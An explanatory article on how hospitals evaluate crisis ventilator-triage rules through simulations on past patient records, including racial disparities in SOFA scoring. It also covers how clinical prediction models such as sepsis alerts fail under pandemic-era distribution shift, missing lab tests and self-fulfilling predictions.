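A hospital cannot test a crisis rule on patients before a shortage, because it would have to refuse people ventilators that were available. Researchers use the records of past patients who all received a ventilator. They simulate a shortage, apply the rule to decide who would have gone without a ventilator, and count how many of the patients who would still have received one survived.

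### Six rules on the same patients

Herington and colleagues did this with 3,707 admissions to a hospital system in Rochester, New York, between April 2020 and May 2021. A third of the patients had COVID-19, and 72.6 per cent of all the patients survived to leave hospital. The team compared a lottery, ten-year age bands with the youngest first, the raw SOFA score, and the New York, Maryland and Colorado rules in their 2015, 2021 and 2020 versions. To simulate one ventilator for every two patients, their program followed these steps:

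1. Draw patients at random and put them in pairs.
2. Rank the two patients in each pair by the rule, drawing lots if they tie.
3. Give the ventilator to the patient who ranks higher, and look up whether that patient survived in reality.
4. Count the other patient as dead.
5. Continue until every patient has been in a pair, then repeat the whole process 1,000 times and average the results.

A lottery saved half of the patients who actually survived, or 363 per thousand patients. The table shows how much better the other rules did.

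| Rule | Priority levels | Extra lives saved per thousand patients | Extra life-years saved per thousand patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age bands | 8 | 29.1 | 3,419 |
| Colorado | 10 | 26.3 | 2,681 |
| Raw SOFA | 23 | 16.6 | 842 |
| New York | 3 | 13.1 | 409 |
| Maryland | 4 | 8.5 | 423 |

A perfect forecast would have saved about 100 more lives per thousand than the lottery, so even the best rule achieved less than a third of the possible gain.

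Herington and colleagues suspect that New York and Maryland did badly because they have so few priority levels. New York's figures support this: its top tier contained 86 per cent of admissions, so about three pairs of patients in four would have tied and gone to a lottery. In the other quarter, the two patients came from different tiers. The tiers had survival rates of 76, 56 and 48 per cent, and choosing the patient from the better tier, rather than tossing a coin, gains half the difference between the two rates. That saves about 13 lives per thousand patients, which matches the simulation. A hospital can check its own program by hand in the same way.

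Maryland's rule did worse than New York's despite having more levels. A likely reason is its 3-point penalty for serious long-term illness, which the team estimated from diagnosis codes. Among patients of the same age and SOFA score, those with a higher illness score were slightly more likely to survive, so in these records the penalty tended to lower the priority of patients with better odds.

The choice of rule matters most in a moderate shortage. In a mild one, with nine ventilators for every ten patients, age bands saved only 5 more lives per thousand than a lottery and 2.9 more than New York's rule. Herington and colleagues suggest that the choice may then depend on simplicity, openness and public acceptance.

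Pairing patients also limits how much difference a rule can make. A rule favoring younger patients may deny a ventilator to a 50-year-old paired with a 40-year-old, yet give one to an 80-year-old paired with a 90-year-old. The survival rates for each age group imply that giving the ventilators to the youngest half of all the patients would have raised the gain from 29 lives per thousand to about 42.

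In Rochester, the rules that saved more lives generally saved more life-years too, although many ethicists had assumed that planners must choose between the two goals. The goals aligned because younger patients had longer left to live and were more likely to survive. Survival was 90 per cent at ages 25 to 34 and 60 per cent at 75 to 84. This is an average result for whole rules, so the goals can still conflict for a particular pair of patients, like the earlier 30-year-old and 70-year-old, where the older patient has the better odds. They could also conflict in an epidemic that was deadlier for young adults. The life-year figures are rougher than the counts of lives because the team took life expectancy from national tables and adjusted it for illness using data on older people.

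### Replaying a crisis day by day

The Rochester simulation covers only initial triage. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* added reassessment, using the records of 674 patients from the city's first wave of COVID-19. During the 15-day simulated crisis, 164 people were refused a ventilator or taken off one under New York's rule, and about 154 of them were already on one. In reality, 44 per cent of those 164 patients had survived, compared with 35 per cent of the patients who received the reassigned ventilators. The difference could be due to chance (P = 0.06), but it suggests that the rule may have moved ventilators to people who were less likely to survive.

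The problem arose in the lowest priority group, where New York's rule places many patients who have not improved after a trial period and then draws lots among them. Nearly half of the people left without a ventilator in the simulation had already been on one for at least a week and had a middling SOFA score, or a low one that was not improving. In reality, 61 per cent of these patients survived. When the researchers ranked the lowest group by current SOFA score instead of drawing lots, 24 more people were left without a ventilator, but the number of real survivors among everyone left without one fell from about 73 to about 47.

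Some of the same researchers have since built a platform for comparing rules, described in *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It holds the records of 2,365 patients and covers eight strategies: a lottery, first come, first served, New York's rule and the improved version, and rules from Maryland, Pittsburgh, the University of California and Saskatchewan. As in the earlier study, the crisis begins when 95 per cent of the hospital system's ventilators are in use. It ends after two consecutive days with spare ventilators. The program allocates ventilators at ten each morning, so any that become free later in the day are not reallocated until the next morning. It reassesses patients on the days each rule specifies.

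The team ran each strategy 10,000 times but published only the method, saying the results would follow separately. No paper with those results seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The method paper is still useful because it reports what the program leaves out. Walsh and colleagues could not encode some of the conditions that exclude patients under New York's and Saskatchewan's rules, or the predicted risks of death in the 2021 Pittsburgh policy. Their Pittsburgh rule therefore combines the 2020 SOFA bands with the 2021 adjustment for deprived neighbourhoods. When results appear, they will apply to this hybrid, which no hospital has adopted as written.

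### What the rules do to different groups

In the Rochester simulation, most rules helped Black and Hispanic patients more than White patients. Compared with a lottery, age bands saved 102 more lives per thousand Black patients, 144 per thousand Hispanic patients and 4 per thousand White patients. The gains from New York's rule were much more even, at 16, 11 and 13 lives per thousand. Herington and colleagues call choosing New York's rule for its equality "levelling down", which means reducing inequality by making some people worse off with little benefit to anyone else. That is a little too strong, because switching from age bands to New York's rule would save 9 more lives per thousand White patients. In a cohort like Rochester's, the switch would save about 25 more White patients and about 70 fewer Black and Hispanic patients.

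Other studies reached different conclusions. Bhavani, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation of Ventilator Allocation in Critically Ill Patients with COVID-19*, ran a similar simulation with patients from the Chicago area. Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, analysed scores that nurses in six Boston-area hospitals had collected in case rationing began. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* did the same with daily scores from two Miami hospitals.

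| Study | Patients | What it compared | Result for Black patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Herington and colleagues, Rochester | 3,707 on ventilators, 34% with COVID-19 | Lives saved by each rule | Larger gains than for White patients under most rules |
| Bhavani and colleagues, Chicago | 998 on ventilators, all with COVID-19 | Survival under each rule | 29% under a SOFA rule, against 33% overall; average under youngest first |
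| Riviello and colleagues, Boston | 498 in intensive care, 46% with COVID-19 | Share in the lowest priority group | 15.2%, against 8.1% of other patients |
| *Assessment of Disparities*, Miami | 1,127 in hospital, 61% on COVID-19 wards | Priority scores | No difference from White patients |

Part of the disagreement comes from the mix of patients. In Chicago, Black patients had an average SOFA score of 9.2, against 7.5 for White patients, and were twice as likely to have a severe long-term illness. In Rochester, the averages were 3.5 for Black patients and 3.7 for White patients. The Rochester team used scores from the day before a patient went on a ventilator, while the Chicago team used the worst values from the first day in intensive care. This may explain why all the Chicago scores are higher, but not why the gap between the groups reversed. Herington and colleagues suggest that Black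 and Hispanic patients living in worse social conditions may have been more likely to go to another hospital system in the area. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* reports a pattern similar to Chicago's among 2,320 patients in the Yale New Haven system, where Black patients were more likely than White patients to have a score of 6 or more, while Hispanic patients were not.

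In Boston, 72 per cent of the Black patients had COVID-19, compared with 32 per cent of the White patients. When Riviello and colleagues looked separately at patients with and without the disease, they found no racial difference in priority. These subgroups were small, and the main result depends on 12 Black patients in the lowest-priority group.

Black patients were on average eight years younger than White patients in Rochester and about five years younger in Chicago, so a rule that puts younger people first helps them in both places. In Boston, the median ages were 68 and 69, so the same rule would have done little for Black patients. In Bhavani and colleagues' simulation, a youngest-first rule saved the most lives, but only 2.6 per cent of patients aged 80 or over survived under it, compared with 24 per cent under a lottery.

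The studies also measured fairness in different ways, and the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) covers 111,885 admissions to intensive care at 118 American hospitals before the pandemic. Under New York's cut-offs, 82.5 per cent of Black patients and 83.0 per cent of White patients fell in the top priority tier. A study that compared only priority levels, like the one in Miami, would have found nothing wrong. But within that tier, 4.0 per cent of Black patients and 5.1 per cent of White patients died. The score had made Black patients look sicker than they were, so some of those in lower tiers belonged in the top one.

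Miller and colleagues estimated that the strictest cut-offs would wrongly exclude 15.6 per cent of Black patients in a severe shortage. In *Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises*, Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021) put the figure at 9.4 per cent among patients with sepsis or failing lungs at 27 hospitals. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a study of 166,751 intensive-care patients in which SOFA and two other severity scores predicted more deaths among Black and Hispanic patients than occurred.

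In Boston, by contrast, the score predicted deaths about equally well for Black and White patients, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.78, and a calibration test found no significant error in either group. More Black patients were in the lowest group because more of them were severely ill, so a more accurate score would not have changed this. People who object to the Boston result have to rely on the moral case for correcting for disadvantage, not on the score's accuracy.

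The same rule can look fair or unfair depending on the measure, even within one simulation. When ventilators were allocated by age band in the Rochester simulation, 60 per cent of Black patients got one, compared with 47 per cent of White patients. But age-adjusted survival was lower for Black patients, at 68 per cent compared with 71 per cent for White patients. Most of that gap existed without any shortage, when the adjusted rates were 82 and 85 per cent.

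### Correcting for creatinine

One suspected source of error is creatinine, which determines most patients' SOFA points for the kidneys. Black patients have higher levels on average than White patients whose kidneys work equally well. In the version of the Pittsburgh rule that Walsh and colleagues encoded, the best SOFA band ends at a score of 5, so a single extra point can move a patient out of it. Miller and colleagues found that Black patients had 9 per cent lower odds of dying than White patients with the same kidney points, and Ashana and colleagues found that leaving creatinine out of the score reduced its racial error.

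*What Should Be Roles of Federal Clinician Governors in Motivating Equity* (Mikell, Savage Hoggard and Schmidt, 2023) reviews the proposed remedies, which include dropping creatinine, replacing it with cystatin C (another blood marker of kidney function), and adjusting the points for group averages. In 2021, Colorado replaced its SOFA score with a modified version meant to reduce the bias. Massachusetts limited the points for people who have chronic kidney disease and high creatinine, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Addressing Disparities in Crisis Standard of Care Implementation*.

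Colorado's correction has had little testing. Colorado Politics (2022) reported that the state had never activated its crisis standards for hospitals, and Herington and colleagues simulated only the earlier version. Mikell and colleagues report that in Jezmir's study the older Colorado rule was less accurate for Black patients, picking the patient more likely to survive 63 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent among White patients. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from creatinine.

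Dropping creatinine will probably bring only a partial improvement. Kidney failure does make death more likely, so removing the measure discards useful information along with the bias. Miller and colleagues also found an error in the opposite direction, with Black patients having 9 per cent higher odds of dying than White patients with the same points for blood clotting. Nor does dropping creatinine address the problem in Boston, where the score was about equally accurate for both groups.

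For that problem, Mikell and colleagues discuss reserving some ventilators for patients from disadvantaged areas, or using an index of social vulnerability to break ties. A lottery is simpler, and in Chicago it gave all groups similar survival. But when Riviello and colleagues simulated a shortage of 30 ventilators among 244 patients, a lottery caused 23 extra deaths, compared with 8 under the priority score. With a shortage of 140 ventilators, the lottery caused 88 extra deaths and the score caused 76. The lottery did not consistently help any racial group.

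### Assumptions the simulations share

All these simulations assume, at least in their main results, that a patient who is refused a ventilator dies. Riviello and colleagues defend this assumption for their hospitals, where doctors were already using ventilators only after other treatments had failed. Bhavani and colleagues tested it by letting 10 per cent of refused patients survive, and found similar results. Walsh and colleagues also ran versions in which patients who had survived in reality but were refused a ventilator in the simulation died only 70 or 90 per cent of the time, but they have not published those results either.

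Like Li and colleagues' tests of their learned rule, these apply one death rate to every survivor who is refused, which makes them weaker than they look. Let S be the number of patients who survived in reality, R the number of those survivors whom a rule leaves without a ventilator, and d the share of them who die as a result. The number of survivors under the rule is then

S − d × R

The rule with the smallest R comes first, and the value of d does not change the order of the rules. Setting d to 70 per cent, for example, would reduce the gain from age bands in Rochester from 29 lives per thousand to 20.

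The ranking of allocation rules can change if some patients are more likely than others to survive without a ventilator. In simulation, giving ventilators to the youngest half of the Rochester patients saves 42 more lives per thousand than a lottery. But suppose that a fifth of the survivors in the younger half would have lived without a ventilator, and none in the older half. The lottery leaves half of the younger patients without one, and enough of them would survive to cancel almost the whole gain. Nobody knows whether the true share is near a fifth, but a hospital that wants to rely on such a rule should find out how large the share would have to be to cancel the gain.

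The New York City study shows that counting missing test results as normal can give top priority to patients with a poor chance of survival. In its simulated crisis, 31 per cent of the patients in the top priority group lacked at least three of the six SOFA components. Only 20 per cent of those patients survived, about the same as in the lowest priority group. Their low scores reflected missing data, which was more common during the crisis than at other times. At reassessment, the same assumption can lead to a patient losing a ventilator. If nobody measures bilirubin on the first day and a test two days later adds 2 points, the patient appears to have worsened by 2 points even if their liver function has not changed.

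The simulations also assume that nobody manipulates the scores. Most of the records come from patients whose SOFA score was not used to decide who got care, so doctors had no reason to distort it. Under a real crisis rule, they would have a reason. In the later Boston scoring system, a patient with a SOFA score of 7 got 2 points, and the doctor added 2 more if the patient was unlikely to live five years. Those extra points moved the patient from the highest priority group to the middle one. A doctor who wanted to protect the patient could avoid adding them by giving an optimistic prognosis. None of these studies estimated how much such optimism would change the results.

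Finally, repeating a simulation 1,000 times can make its results look more certain than they are. Herington and colleagues report that age bands saved 144.2 lives per thousand Hispanic patients, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 142.6 to 145.8. This interval reflects only random variation in the pairing. The cohort included 152 Hispanic admissions, and a different outcome for one of them could move the estimate by as much as 3.3, about the width of the interval. To capture that uncertainty, a program also has to sample patients with replacement from the original records for each run.

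### A checklist for a hospital's own test

- Test the exact version of the rule that the hospital would use, and list every clause that the program leaves out or simplifies.
- Take the data from the feed that the crisis software would use. The Rochester hospitals built one that updated every 30 minutes. Check a sample of the automatic scores against patients' charts, as one of the Miami hospitals did.
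- Include everyone who would have competed for the resource. Report how many patients the test excludes and how many of them survived. In Rochester, incomplete records ruled out 897 of 4,604 admissions.
- Replay real arrivals and departures day by day, with reassessment, at several levels of shortage.
- Compare the rule with a lottery, with first come, first served, and with a perfect forecast.
- Compare the real survival of patients who lose a ventilator with that of the patients who receive it. If the first figure is higher, the rule for reassessment needs to change.
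- For each racial group, age group and disability group with enough patients, report the share who get the resource, the share who survive, and the death rate at each priority level. Decide before the test how large a difference would be unacceptable.
- Vary the chance of survival without the resource from patient to patient, and find the point at which another rule would do better.
- Fill in missing results in at least two ways, for example as normal and as typical for similar patients, and count how many decisions change.
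- Improve the judgement-based part of the score for one patient in ten, and see how many other patients lose their place.
- Redraw the patients as well as the lotteries when calculating confidence intervals.
- Run the same patients through the crisis mode itself, and investigate every case in which its ranking differs from the simulation's.

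## When patients, treatments and records no longer match the training data

A simulation on old records shows how a rule would have treated patients the hospital has already had. A learned risk model depends on past patients too, and a crisis can bring patients, treatments and records unlike those behind its formula. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it now meets. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* defines it as a change in the joint probability distribution of the inputs, x, such as temperature and blood pressure, and the outcome, y, such as death. That distribution has two parts:

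P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

A crisis can change how common each kind of patient is, P(x), or the risk for a patient of that kind, P(y | x). It can also make treatments unavailable or interrupt record-keeping, and these changes need separate fixes.

### Four ways a crisis breaks a model

When hospitals cancelled planned operations in spring 2020, they lost many of their healthiest inpatients. If only the mix of patients, P(x), changes, someone with a given set of signs has the same risk as before. A model can still cause trouble even if it estimates each patient's risk correctly, because an alert designed for a ward of fairly healthy people goes off far more often on a ward of sick ones. The model may also do badly on kinds of patient who were rare in its training data.

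A new disease can change P(y | x), the probability of an outcome given the same signs. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, followed deaths from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, across 431,017 hospital stays in Massachusetts. Mortality among patients with sepsis from COVID-19 fell from 33.4 per cent in the first quarter of the study, which began in March 2020, to 14.9 per cent in the last, in late 2022. Mortality from presumed bacterial sepsis stayed at about 14.5 per cent. A model that assumed the bacterial death rate would have understated the risk of COVID-19 sepsis by more than half at the start, and one refitted on those first months would have overstated it more than twofold by the end.

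Most risk models assume normal care, but a crisis can also take treatments away. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, cites an English study in which predictions of heart disease drifted away from the true rates, probably because more people were taking statins. In a crisis, patients lose treatments instead, and some are affected much more than others. Suppose a model gives two patients a 20 per cent risk of death, and one needs dialysis while the other needs antibiotics. If dialysis becomes unavailable, the first patient's risk may rise to 90 per cent, but the model will still show 20 per cent for both. Nobody seems to have published a test of a hospital model after a crisis took a treatment away, so the size of this error in practice is unknown.

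Finally, staff may stop keeping the records a model relies on. This matters even if every remaining measurement is correct, because models are also trained on patterns in when and how staff measure. A doctor who orders a blood test at three in the morning is probably worried about the patient. Finlayson and colleagues cite research in which, for up to 86 per cent of laboratory tests, the timing of the order contributed more to a model's predictions than the result did. They also describe an intensive-care model that suddenly failed when a hospital switched to record software that stored even identical measurements slightly differently.

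A hospital's own efforts to save supplies can have the same effect. When ECU Health cut back on blood cultures, a model that treated a culture order as a sign of suspected infection would have received far fewer such signs, although there was no reason to think fewer patients were infected. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports such damage at a Toronto hospital, where the AUROC of a mortality model fell by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease after doctors changed how often they ordered two common blood tests.

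### The sepsis alerts of spring 2020

The best-documented failure involves a sepsis alert from Epic, a maker of hospital record software. The model gives a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of developing sepsis within six hours, and the University of Michigan's hospital sent an alert at a score of 6 (University of Michigan, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). Wong, Cao and colleagues (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, 2021) applied that threshold to scores from four health systems and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

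| Week | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. Patients, treatments and records usually drift from the training data much more slowly. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation*, a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 and used in 2017 to 2019 missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms per 100 intensive-care patients.

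*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) attributes the Michigan failure to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues are more cautious. They did not test whether the alerts were correct, and they point out that the patients who remained in hospital were sicker on average. Karandeep Singh, who heads the committee that oversees the hospital's clinical AI, is an author of both papers.

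The drop in patient numbers could explain part of the rise without any fault in the model. If none of the patients who stayed away would have triggered an alert, the remaining patients would still have produced 953 alerts a day, and the share would have risen from 9 to 14 per cent. The other 410 or so alerts a day could have come from sicker patients or from false alarms.

To illustrate the effect of false alarms, suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, a prevalence of 5 per cent. A sepsis alert goes off for 80 per cent of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and does not go off for 90 per cent of the others (its specificity).

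| Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 70% | 40 | 285 | 12% |

If specificity falls to 70 per cent, nurses must answer 325 alerts instead of 135 to find the same 40 patients. Some alert systems are nearly that inaccurate in ordinary use. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a sensitivity of 62 per cent, a specificity of 87.6 per cent and sepsis in 3.3 per cent of hospital stays, so only 14.5 per cent of alerts were correct.

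The number of alerts is not enough to tell whether a model has failed. In this example, the share of patients with an alert would rise to 21 per cent if prevalence rose to about 16 per cent or if specificity fell to 82 per cent. In the first case 60 per cent of the alerts would be true, and in the second only 19 per cent. To tell these cases apart, someone has to read the charts of patients who triggered an alert. Fifty charts may be enough. If 30 per cent of alerts are normally true, a random sample of 50 should contain about 15 true ones, and the chance of finding six or fewer would be below 1 per cent.

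Even a correct sepsis alert may prompt the wrong response. Wong and colleagues note that many hospitals built their sepsis routines around bacterial infection, and that those routines may not suit a patient with COVID-19.

### Blood tests that nobody ran

When software counts missing blood tests as normal, a very sick patient can move up the priority list because an overwhelmed laboratory hasn't run the tests. For example, a patient with a true SOFA score of 9 could be given a lower score if three of the blood tests are missing.

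| Organ system | True points | Recorded points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lungs | 3 | 3 |
| Circulation | 1 | 1 |
| Brain | 0 | 0 |
| Blood clotting | 1 | 0, no platelet count |
| Liver | 2 | 0, no bilirubin |
| Kidneys | 2 | 0, no creatinine |
| Total | 9 | 4 |

New York's rule, which Herington and colleagues simulated, puts a score of 4 in the first tier and a score of 9 in the second. A patient who should score 9 but scores 4 because of missing tests therefore moves ahead of a less ill patient with complete tests and a score of 8.

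Counting a missing test as normal is a fair guess in ordinary times, because doctors often skip tests for patients who look well. In a surge, staff may skip a test because they have no time or the patient has just arrived. *Simulation of New York City’s Ventilator Allocation Guideline* reports that about half of the daily scores lacked a component, most often the one for the brain or the liver. When the researchers excluded patients with three or more missing components, the priority tiers separated patients by survival more clearly.

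Live hospital software handles missing tests in the same way. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* describes a program at Yale New Haven Hospital that calculated SOFA scores every four hours. If a value was missing, the program looked back up to 72 hours for an earlier one and, if it found none, gave 0 points, the score for a normal result. Five physicians scored 50 patients by hand, and the median disagreement with the program was 0 points. This is good evidence that the program added up the scores correctly, but it would not reveal errors caused by counting missing tests as normal if the physicians did the same.

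According to *The SOFA score*, clinical trial researchers have other ways to fill gaps: some carry the last value forward, and others average the values before and after the gap. Neither method helps much at initial triage, when a new patient has no earlier value and the later one isn't available yet. A safer display would show the range of possible scores. The patient in the example has three missing components worth 0 to 4 points each, so the total could be anywhere from 4 to 16, which covers all three of New York's tiers. The triage team would then know it needs the tests before it can rank this patient.

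If the laboratory can run only one test, clinicians can use a modified SOFA score that needs only creatinine. It leaves out platelets, uses a fingertip oxygen reading for the lungs, and replaces bilirubin with a visual check for jaundice. *Current Utility of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score* reports an AUROC of 0.84 for this version and 0.83 for the original in critically ill patients. A hospital could not keep New York's cut-offs unchanged, because the modified total covers one fewer organ system.

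### Predictions that come true because staff act on them

If a hospital refuses ventilators to patients with a poor forecast, many of them will die, and its records will then seem to confirm the forecast. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) worked out when this happens. They call a model harmful if a group of patients does worse once doctors act on its predictions, and self-fulfilling if its AUROC then stays the same or rises. A model can be both. In the case closest to crisis care, doctors who used to treat everyone start to treat only patients with a good forecast, and the AUROC cannot fall if the treatment helps every group.

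In a hypothetical group of 200 patients with failing lungs, half have a good prognosis, with a 70 per cent chance of survival on a ventilator and 50 per cent without one. The other half have a poor prognosis, with a 40 per cent chance of survival on a ventilator and 5 per cent without.

| Who gets a ventilator | Survivors | Model's AUROC afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 200 patients | 110 | 0.65 |
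| The 100 with a good forecast | 75 | 0.85 |
| The 100 with a poor forecast | 90 | 0.55 |

With 100 ventilators, treating the patients with a poor forecast saves 15 more lives than treating the others, because a ventilator raises their chance of survival by 35 percentage points rather than 20. But judged by AUROC, the model looks almost useless under this policy and excellent under the other, so a committee that watched only the AUROC would choose the policy that saves fewer lives.

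Good calibration does not prove that a model helps patients either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, the resulting change in treatment had no effect on outcomes. Their proofs cover a deliberately simple setting, with two kinds of patient and a policy of treating everyone or no one before the model was introduced, so they do not show how large the problem is in a real hospital.

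Retraining a model on records shaped by its own predictions can make an error permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts 9 per cent survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only above 10 per cent, so these patients go without it and die. When analysts refit the model on the new records, it predicts 0 per cent. ECMO might meanwhile have improved enough to save some of these patients, but nobody would find out. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in coma care, where doctors withdraw life support after a poor prognosis and the patient's death appears to confirm it.

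The reverse can happen with warnings. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, doctors respond to a prediction of septic shock and prevent the shock, so the model seems to overestimate the risk. When nobody is free to respond during a crisis, more of the predicted shocks would occur, and the same model would look more accurate.

Hospitals therefore need to record which patients they refused treatment, and why. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, although this leaves less data to learn from. Balcarcel and colleagues prefer models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. These models need either trial data or strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

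A crisis rule that breaks ties by lottery could supply some of the evidence on benefit that ordinary records lack. When chance decides which tied patient gets the ventilator, the difference in survival between winners and losers is an unbiased estimate of the ventilator's effect on survival for such patients. The hospital would have to record each draw, who was in it, and what happened to them, including whether any loser later got a ventilator.

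### Hospitals in war and disaster

After an earthquake or during a war, all four changes can happen at once. People arrive from other towns with unfamiliar injuries and no medical records, drugs and power run out, and staff keep notes on paper or not at all. Patients also leave before anyone knows their outcomes, so the hospital cannot check whether predictions were right.

Few published studies evaluate decision support in these conditions, and most of the documented failures involve simpler equipment, such as the drug cabinets in Joplin. A program that needed power, a network and a laboratory would have been of little use there or at Bellevue, where staff were planning how to share electrical outlets.

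The closest measured evidence comes from an overwhelmed but still functioning hospital in Lima. In *Comparison of the performance of four clinical prediction rules for mortality*, Azañero-Haro and Soto (2026) reviewed the paper charts of patients admitted with COVID-19 pneumonia between March and December 2020, nearly half of whom died. Of the 1,963 patients in their database, the records of 889 lacked at least one item needed to calculate all four scores.

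| Score | Main inputs | Patients with enough data | AUROC in the 1,074 complete cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| q-CSI | Breathing rate, oxygen saturation, oxygen flow | 94% | 0.85 |
| ISARIC-4C | Age, sex, illnesses, bedside signs, two blood tests | 72% | 0.82 |
| SEIMC | Age, illnesses, oxygen saturation, blood counts, kidney function | 91% | 0.78 |
| CALL | Age, illnesses, two blood tests | 72% | 0.69 |

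The score with the fewest inputs was also the most accurate, so staff at this hospital would have lost no accuracy by doing without laboratory tests. However, the researchers left out some patients because they died or went home early, and doctors reconstructed the scores from handwritten notes in 2022 instead of using them at the bedside. The q-CSI also counts a high oxygen flow as a sign of severe illness. If a hospital short of oxygen turns down everyone's supply, patients will lose points on that item without getting better, although their falling oxygen saturation should add some points back.

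### Detecting the change

In a fast surge, a hospital needs signs that a model may no longer fit its patients before it knows which of them will survive. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating medical AI, recommends monitoring the spread of predicted risks, the model's confidence, and the statistics of its inputs. It also recommends checking these separately for different groups of patients, because a stable average can hide a change in one group. Missing values and the age of the latest test result are also worth monitoring.

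Subasri and colleagues tested this kind of monitoring on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their program used a statistical test to check whether a mortality model's recent outputs could come from the same distribution as its outputs for earlier patients. The test did not require data on who had died. They found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, but a moving 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave. A hospital that reviewed its models once a quarter could easily have missed it.

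When an alarm shows that something has changed, someone still has to find the cause. In mid-2023, monitoring at Clalit Health Services in Israel detected an unexpected change in one blood test, which staff traced to a new testing kit, according to *A global log for medical AI (2025)*. By 18 months, the kit would have moved the predicted risk by more than one percentage point for only about 1 per cent of patients.

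Misidentifying why the data changed can lead to a harmful correction. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare (2026)* describes two hospitals whose monitoring equipment produces different data for the same patient, which can look statistically like a difference between patients. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites research in which recalibrating could make calibration worse if analysts mistook a change in the inputs for a change in how common a disease was, or the reverse.

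| What has changed | Early sign | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | Different ages, diagnoses or predicted risks, but a sample of alerts is as accurate as before | Reset the alert threshold, and check groups who were rare in the training data |
| Link between signs and outcome | Staff disagree with predictions, or death rates differ from those predicted for similar patients | Recalibrate if the ranking still holds; otherwise retrain |
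| Treatments | The pharmacy or equipment store reports a shortage | Hide predictions for patients who need the missing treatment |
| Records | More missing values, older results, unusual test times | Use a model with fewer inputs, or one trained on equally thin records |

Staff may be the first to notice a mismatch. At Michigan, nurses reported the problem, so Finlayson and colleagues want hospitals to make reporting easy and to let staff know what happened after they reported a problem.

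### Recalibrating and retraining

The simplest recalibration multiplies every patient's predicted odds of death by the same factor. If 20 per cent of patients with a predicted risk of 10 per cent die, their actual odds are 1 to 4 rather than the predicted 1 to 9, so the factor is 2.25. This factor raises a predicted risk of 40 per cent to 60 per cent. Under the 2021 Pittsburgh policy, a patient with that predicted risk would go from 2 points to 3.

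Recalibration of this kind doesn't change the order in which the model ranks patients. It helps when the hospital uses fixed thresholds or bands and the model still ranks patients correctly. It can't help with the two patients of whom one needs dialysis and the other antibiotics, because only one patient's risk has changed. It also requires outcomes from patients who received the care the prediction assumes. If the hospital is already rationing, the extra deaths may have occurred because it refused patients that care.

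*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) compared recalibration with retraining when records become sparse. One model used the measurements from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care and their trends. A second model also used the timing and frequency of those measurements. With full records from more than 200 hospitals, the second model predicted deaths slightly better.

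Pike then deleted measurements at random. With a quarter of them left, the second model did worse than the first, and the difference was larger when the last 12 hours of records were missing. Recalibration restored the second model's lead when half of the measurements remained, but it did not clearly do so when only a quarter remained, and it failed to when the last 12 hours were missing. Retraining on records with as many measurements missing restored the lead both when half remained and when a quarter did. The retrained model did worse on full records, so a hospital would need to keep both versions and switch between them.

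With the same number of measurements, predictions were better when the measurements were spread across the 48 hours than when Pike chose them at random. A short-staffed unit that depends on such a model should try to measure at regular intervals. But real staff do not skip measurements at random. They probably skip patients who look well, which Pike did not simulate.

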